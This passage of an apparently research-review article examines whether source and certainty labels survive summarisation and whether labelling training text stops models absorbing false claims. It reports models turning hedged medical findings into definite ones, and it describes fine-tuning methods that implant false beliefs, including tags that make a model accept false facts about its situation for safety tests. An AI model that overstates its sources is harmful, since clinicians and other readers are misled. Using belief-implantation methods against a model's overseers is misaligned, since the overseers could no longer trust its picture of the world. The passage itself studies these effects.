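The experiment also measures only whether a label survives, not whether a later model follows it. Some models in Kwon's earlier tests ignored a tag that was in their input. A real assistant would also have to fill in the fields itself, and it could make mistakes, such as marking a rumour as established. In a pilot with ten notes, seven kept their status through compression when a model wrote them in labelled fields, compared with three when it did not.

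### Why ten claims gave the wrong answer

Kwon first ran the comparison on ten claims, all about office work. At the same two limits, the fields' advantage was only 3.7 percentage points on each model, which could easily have been chance. Over a wider range of limits, the fields seemed to have an advantage on Claude's Haiku and Opus models but not on its Sonnet models.

Kwon believed this difference between models was real and checked it by having a single model rescore the results. The rescoring showed the same difference, but it couldn't reveal the problem with the choice of claims. With only ten claims, the wording of about three could determine the average. Sonnet 4.5 had appeared to show no effect, but it showed a 15-point advantage when tested with 60 claims.

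Kwon had written the extra claims after seeing the disappointing first result, and could have unintentionally favoured ones that suited the labelled format. To rule this out, Kwon wrote another 60 claims and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The status survived in 28.6% of cases with fields and 13.1% with asides, almost the same difference as before.

### What makes a label last

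A labelled field differs from an aside in several ways, so Kwon tested four more formats. The table shows the deadline remark in each format and how often its status survived, calculated from the differences Kwon reports. A slash marks a new line.

| Format | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline is in May (per the user; unconfirmed) | 14% | 41% |
| The deadline is in May (per the user; unconfirmed). Filed with the rest. | 15% | 31% |
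| The deadline is in May / from the user / unconfirmed | 21% | 43% |
| The deadline is in May. Per the user; unconfirmed. | 21% | 54% |
| The deadline is in May. This came from the user. It is unconfirmed. | 34% | 54% |
| The deadline is in May / SOURCE: the user / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed | 30% | 56% |

Adding labels to the three-line format raised survival by about 10 points on Haiku and 13 on Sonnet. Extra length didn't help either model. It appears to have lowered survival on Sonnet, but Kwon's second measure, a word-list checker, showed a change in the opposite direction, so the harm is doubtful. The checker showed no benefit from labels, but this is weak evidence against them because the checker doesn't count an entry such as "CERTAINTY: rumor" as a sign of doubt.

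Full sentences did about as well as labelled fields on both models. Replacing the shorter unbracketed version with full sentences helped Haiku a lot and Sonnet hardly at all, so the best wording depends on the model. Labelled fields have the practical advantage that a simple program can check whether they are still there.

The fields worked least well when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, and the account plan said Berlin did. A single source field has to hold both statements, so it becomes the kind of crowded clause that compression tends to remove. Across seven claims of this kind, the fields' advantage was about 12 points on Haiku and close to zero on Sonnet. Seven claims are too few to establish the cause, and Kwon hasn't tested a format with several source fields. The weakness is still important because readers most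 need to know who said what when sources conflict.

### Summaries that overstate their sources

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) found similar losses in medical summaries. Three models each summarised 1,200 clinical documents for another clinician. The documents contained 9,184 phrases that show how certain a finding is, such as "possible pneumonia". The table covers only the findings that remained in the summaries, which was about half when the models had no special instructions.

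| Model | Same certainty | Made definite | Same certainty, with instruction | Made definite, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 42% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 38% | 63% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 38% | 56% | 29% |

The instruction was to preserve uncertain statements, add no new diagnoses and use only the source. It helped, but the models still turned about a quarter of the findings into definite statements. They did worse when they rewrote documents for patients. Without the instruction, they kept the original certainty in only 34–39% of those cases.

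Gemini identified the level of certainty 78% of the time when asked about one phrase directly, so many of its errors probably don't come from misunderstanding the phrase. The exact rates are less certain, because the researchers used fixed rules to find the phrases, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. More than a third of the phrases expressed definite absence, as in "no pneumonia", so the percentages cover more than doubtful diagnoses.

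*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the rewriting of single sentences, a task that requires little cutting. Five models rewrote scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. On average, expressed certainty changed in 30% of GPT-5.4 nano's outputs and 49% of Llama 3.3 70B's. The highest rate was 75%, for a Gemini 3.1 model rewriting findings as newspaper reports. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

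When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the medical sentences repeatedly, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This matters for stored notes, which software may condense many times. Another language model judged the changes in certainty, and its judgments matched the average human judgment more closely than a typical person's did. But people often disagreed with one another, so the rates depend partly on how large a change must be to count.

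People overstate findings too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which media coverage inflated about 30% of scientific findings. The overstatement can also start in the paper itself. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate the strength of claims in eight journals. In the six outside the humanities and social sciences, papers made their main claim more strongly in the abstract than in the discussion, so a model that reads only the abstract starts from the stronger version.

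A summary can also apply a finding too broadly. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with their sources. One paper reported that a procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in a particular group of patients, and DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Summaries from DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B contained broad conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the original abstracts did. Summaries from Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

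Newer models have replaced all of these. The scoring was also strict, since changing "was" to "is" could count as a broader claim. But when the researchers applied the same criteria to human experts' summaries of medical articles, the models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests this may be because models interpret general statements without words like "some" or "most" more broadly than scientists may intend.

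Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Du and colleagues' instruction worked better, perhaps because it specified what to preserve, but the two studies measured different errors.

Hedges don't always disappear in summaries. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci inserted a diagnosis into the records of 300 hospital patients, worded as an open possibility but unsupported by the rest of the record. When six recent open models summarised the records, they presented the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. This is far below Du and colleagues' rates, but the studies used different models, tasks and scoring. Liu and colleagues knew which diagnosis to look for, and a clinician on the team agreed with the automatic scoring in 22 of 24 cases.

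The main model, Gemma 4 26B, still added the doubtful diagnosis to 24.6% of summaries when it was related to the patient's main condition and to 16.1% when it wasn't. The clinician considered 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those appeared in the summary, all still marked as possible, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care.

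## Does labelling the training text help?

Training documents and their labels, unlike the labels on stored notes, are normally not in the model's input when it answers. They leave only small changes in the model's weights.

Some developers do label their training text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large model of that name, describes putting a short string before each document that gives its type, language, subject area and source. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, the developers stopped training the model to predict the label and trained it only to predict the document that followed. From then on, training reduced

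L = −Σ log P(xₜ | M, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where M is the label and xₜ is the document's t-th token. L falls whenever the model gives the document's real next token a higher probability.

Suppose M warns that a document is false, and the document says that cakes bake at 450°F. L falls by the same amount whether the model makes "450" more probable only after such a warning or everywhere, so the formula doesn't favour either change. This problem doesn't arise when a user puts the document and its warning in a prompt, because the model can then use the warning when it answers.

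### Warnings on false documents

Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on documents that warned that a claim was false. The model's belief in the claim, which here means behaving as though it were true, rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without the warnings, belief rose to 92.4%, so the warnings lowered it by less than 4 points. However, models that had the same documents in their context recognised the claim as false.

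In an earlier study, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a different model. For each false fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. Some of the false facts were plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others were blatantly wrong, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

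The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document. One version said the document was synthetic and had been inserted to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts, and another described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". All three reduced belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. The results were similar when the training text was chats instead of documents.

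When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily picked out the disclaimer and called them false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model either doesn't use this ability during training or does recognise the falsehood and absorbs the claim anyway, but their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

Teaching the model how developers implant false beliefs with synthetic documents didn't help either. In one test, the researchers first trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about this method, but it still absorbed the false facts as readily as before.

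### Telling the model to pretend

The researchers did stop the model from absorbing the false facts by training it on chats that opened with a false account of the world and an instruction to pretend that the account was true. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model's answers no longer reflected the false facts, even the plausible ones.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation is that the opening message contained the false facts, so the model could repeat them from its context without storing anything. This can't fully explain the result, because the longer warning also summarised the false account but didn't prevent belief in the plausible cases. The format also mattered, since a similar instruction to pretend, placed at the top of documents instead of chats, lowered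 belief on some tests but didn't remove it.

There is little evidence so far on which other wordings might work. A small, informal follow-up to *Negation Neglect* suggested that attributing a claim to a known fiction writer, or quoting an expert who called it false, reduced the model's belief in it more than a flat denial did. The experimenter later said most of the difference came from phrasing and from the model learning to disbelieve that one claim. The result justifies a larger experiment but does not yet establish how framing affects belief.

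In the 2025 experiments, Slocum and colleagues rewrote the false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. The model's belief in the claims was about the same in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but this changed the documents more heavily, so the cause is uncertain.

### A tag that predicts which statements are right

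Other experiments show that models *can* learn from source marks. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, so the tags themselves gave no clue to which was the reliable one.

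The fine-tuning had two stages. In the first, the training text contained definitions of aliases, along with questions and answers about those aliases. The answers agreed with the definitions that had one tag and contradicted those that had the other. In the second stage, the text contained only definitions of new aliases, all correct, with no answers to show which tag was reliable.

| Stage | Tag | Definition | Questions and answers in training |
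|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Where did abc live? UK |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

The model then answered questions about the new aliases. It did better on aliases with the reliable tag, although it had learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well. The first stage of training had therefore changed what the model learned from text in the second. Researchers call this implicit meta-learning, where ordinary training changes how a model learns from later examples without anyone designing it to.

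The main model had 2.8 billion parameters, and its training data included six questions for each of 4,000 people. The effect was small but statistically reliable. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in other language models and in an image classifier, so it isn't specific to one system.

When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, but it suggests that part of the gap comes from the model discounting the unreliable tag rather than placing extra trust in the reliable one. The reliable tag did do better than the new one when the researchers combined the two stages.

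The model could also rely too heavily on a tag. In another version, definitions with the reliable tag were correct for 95% of the people, and those with the unreliable tag for 5%. The model absorbed the wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than the correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers contradicted the wrong ones. A model could presumably absorb the occasional mistakes of a real source with a good record in the same way.

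*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a related experiment with the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The researchers trained the model on conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots, attributed to two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, they also included unsourced text that agreed with one of the outlets. They then asked the model what the other 20 did.

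The model gave TechNews's description 98% of the time when the further text always agreed with TechNews, 100% when it agreed nine times out of ten, and 92% when it agreed three times out of four. When the sources were equally reliable, the model gave TechNews's description 60% of the time. The model only had to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable one were inconclusive.

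### How a tag might change learning

Each training example changes the model's weights in some direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that after the first stage, a definition and correct answers about its alias changed the weights in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. Learning a definition with the reliable tag therefore also improved the answers.

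It is less clear why training produces this alignment. One theory is that updating the weights on small batches favours it, and the effect did shrink as the batches grew. But larger batches also made the model worse at the whole task, so this is weak evidence for the theory.

Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and later retrieves mostly the reliable kind. Probes of its activations didn't reveal which tag had introduced an alias, at least when the tag came first and the name last, as in the main experiment. So the model probably wasn't recalling the tag and using it to assess the definition's reliability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as an inference about sources, in which reliability is the hypothesis that best explains the rest of the training data. This description fits the behaviour but doesn't identify the mechanism.

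### Why the warnings failed and the tags worked

The results most likely differ because of what else was in the training text. In the alias experiment, thousands of answers agreed with one tag and contradicted the other, so using the tags improved the model's predictions. In the experiments with warnings, the documents kept repeating the false claim, and disbelieving it didn't help the model predict any other part of the fine-tuning text. The rewritten sources had the same limitation, because nothing in the new text showed that famous institutions were right more often than invented ones.

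On this account, a model needs training examples that show how to treat claims that carry a warning. A developer could train a model on many such claims, along with questions and answers that treat them as false, then add documents with warnings about new claims but no such answers. If the model's belief in the new claims stayed low, it would have learned what the warning meant rather than just the answers to particular questions. None of these studies included that test.

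The two sets of results are also more similar than they appear. Even in the first stage of the alias experiment, the model partly learned the unreliable definitions, although this made its answers slightly worse. The researchers suspect that simply seeing an alias next to a name creates an association. The same could happen when a document denies a claim at the top and then repeats it for several paragraphs.

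Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a simple test of whether putting the denial inside the sentence helps. They skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". When asked directly for the name, the model connected aliases to names better after "is" than after "is not". It showed no such difference on questions about the person, such as which country they had lived in. This was a side experiment with a small model, so it doesn't show how a larger one would handle an explicit denial.

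### Keeping a claim tied to its label

A label could limit when a model uses what it learned from a document, rather than teach the model to reject the document. Slocum and colleagues did something like this by starting each false document with a meaningless marker that the model didn't have to predict. After this training, the model mentioned the false claim much less often in unrelated conversations, but it still treated the claim as true when asked about it.

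Sutradhar and Roger (2026) extended the idea in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* by training Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. Some documents had true facts in the tag, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The researchers wanted the model to accept *any* fact in the tag, which is useful for safety tests in which a model must believe something false about its situation.

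The model learned to use the tag for facts it had never seen. When answering simple questions, the original model acted on such a fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The number of different examples therefore matters, as we would expect if the model has to learn a general rule for using the tag.

Training with the tag also did less damage to the model's ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. The researchers gave models the names of real things and invented ones, such as the "Ondari River", and measured how likely each model was to call each one real. Models trained on untagged documents about a single false fact became poor at telling the two apart, while the model trained with tags kept most of its original ability.

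This is the best sign among these studies that a label can confine false material, but the tagged and untagged models differed in more than the tag. Each untagged model saw 10,000 documents about one fact, while the tagged model saw a few hundred about each of thousands of facts. The tagged model's training also included ordinary instructions with an empty tag or no tag. Isolating the tag's effect would require training a model on the same mixture without the tags.

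### Web addresses before documents

Most work on labels in pretraining aims to make models learn faster, rather than to reduce hallucination. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. They did this for the first 90% of training and left the names out for the last 10%, so that the finished model would also work without them.

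A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding the domain names cut the data needed for that score by a third.

Putting a site's name at the start of the prompt could also steer the finished model. It answered 53.6% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with boards.4chan.org and 60.9% with www.factmonster.com, a trivia site. The higher score may only mean that the trivia site's name suggests text with questions and correct answers, so it doesn't show that the model favours better sources. Made-up names, such as factquizmaster.com, helped too. In training, scrambled addresses worked as well as real ones, and the researchers concluded that the labels mainly help by grouping documents from the same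 source.

*Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026), a study of retrieval systems, found that models engaged with a document's provenance in 0% of cases unprompted and 3% when prompted. It suggests this is because training never required them to predict whether a source was reliable. Domain names in pretraining text do give a model a reason to connect a source with its text, but the model can learn which sources are right only if other documents support what those sources say.

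Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested which labels speed up learning in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They found a benefit from full web addresses but none from a rounded quality score or a broad topic label. The addresses helped only when the test prompt included five worked examples. The researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit of leaving the labels out at the end of training, possibly because they used different data and tests.

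Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then tried more detailed labels. These are the average scores on nine tests for models with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, rounded to three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, at least ten times finer | 47.3% |
| Broad topic and format | 46.7% |
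| Specific topic and format | 47.3% |

With either the web address or the finer quality score, the model matched the ordinary model's final result after 60% of the training. Using both gave no lasting extra benefit. The quality score comes closest to a status label, but it rates how educational a page is, not whether its statements are true. Part of the web address's benefit comes from its ending, which often summarises the page and so makes the following words easier to predict.

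Labels can also help a model keep competing facts apart. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked both kinds of model questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, and supplied the location separately in the prompt. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with labels shifted towards the right answers for both countries in 24.1% of pairs, a modest gain over 21.4% for the model trained without them.

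### Did any of this reduce fabrication?

The model that Gao and colleagues trained on labelled text scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while the ordinary model scored 35.2%. Training the ordinary model on more data raised its score to 37.8%, so most of the gain may simply reflect better learning. The researchers also trained each model only once and tested it on a sample of questions. Because the test is multiple-choice, a better score doesn't show that a model invents less when it writes its own answers.

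In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) counted the names of people, places and other specific things in a model's free writing that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Their method added a topic prefix to the training text, but also changed the training task and how the model picked each token. Together, these changes cut the share of unsupported names from 33.3% to 14.5% in a model with 530 billion parameters.

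The topic prefix may account for little of the improvement. Without any new training, the rate fell to 20.9% when the original model always picked its most probable token, though the text became very repetitive. The main comparison can't separate the prefix's effect from the effects of the other two changes.

The clearest evidence comes from a much older kind of model. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) trained small networks to turn a table of facts about a person into a sentence. The training sentences came from Wikipedia, and earlier research had found that 62% of them contained information missing from the table. Training on such examples teaches a model to add unsupported details.

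Fillippova kept all the examples but labelled each with one of five tags, according to how much of the sentence the table didn't support. One way to calculate this was

unsupported share = 1 − (words found in both the sentence and the table) ÷ (words in the sentence)

If seven of a sentence's ten words appear in the table, the share of words missing from the table is 0.3. Another method compared two models, only one of which was given the table. If the model without the table predicted a word better, that word probably hadn't come from the table. When the finished model wrote new sentences, it always received the tag for the least unsupported content.

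Human raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful to the table. This rose to 76% with tags based on shared words and to 66% with tags from the two-model comparison. The tagged models' sentences conveyed about as many of the table's facts as the ordinary model's, so they weren't more faithful merely because they left things out. A model trained only on the cleanest fifth of the examples did less well because it left out more of the table's information.

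Here, labelling the training text directly reduced invented content. The labels described what Filippova wanted to control, there were examples at every level, and the model received the right tag again when it wrote. Filippova also had a table that software could use to check every training sentence. Most web pages come with nothing like this, so a developer who wanted to label them this way would first have to find out which of their statements had any support.
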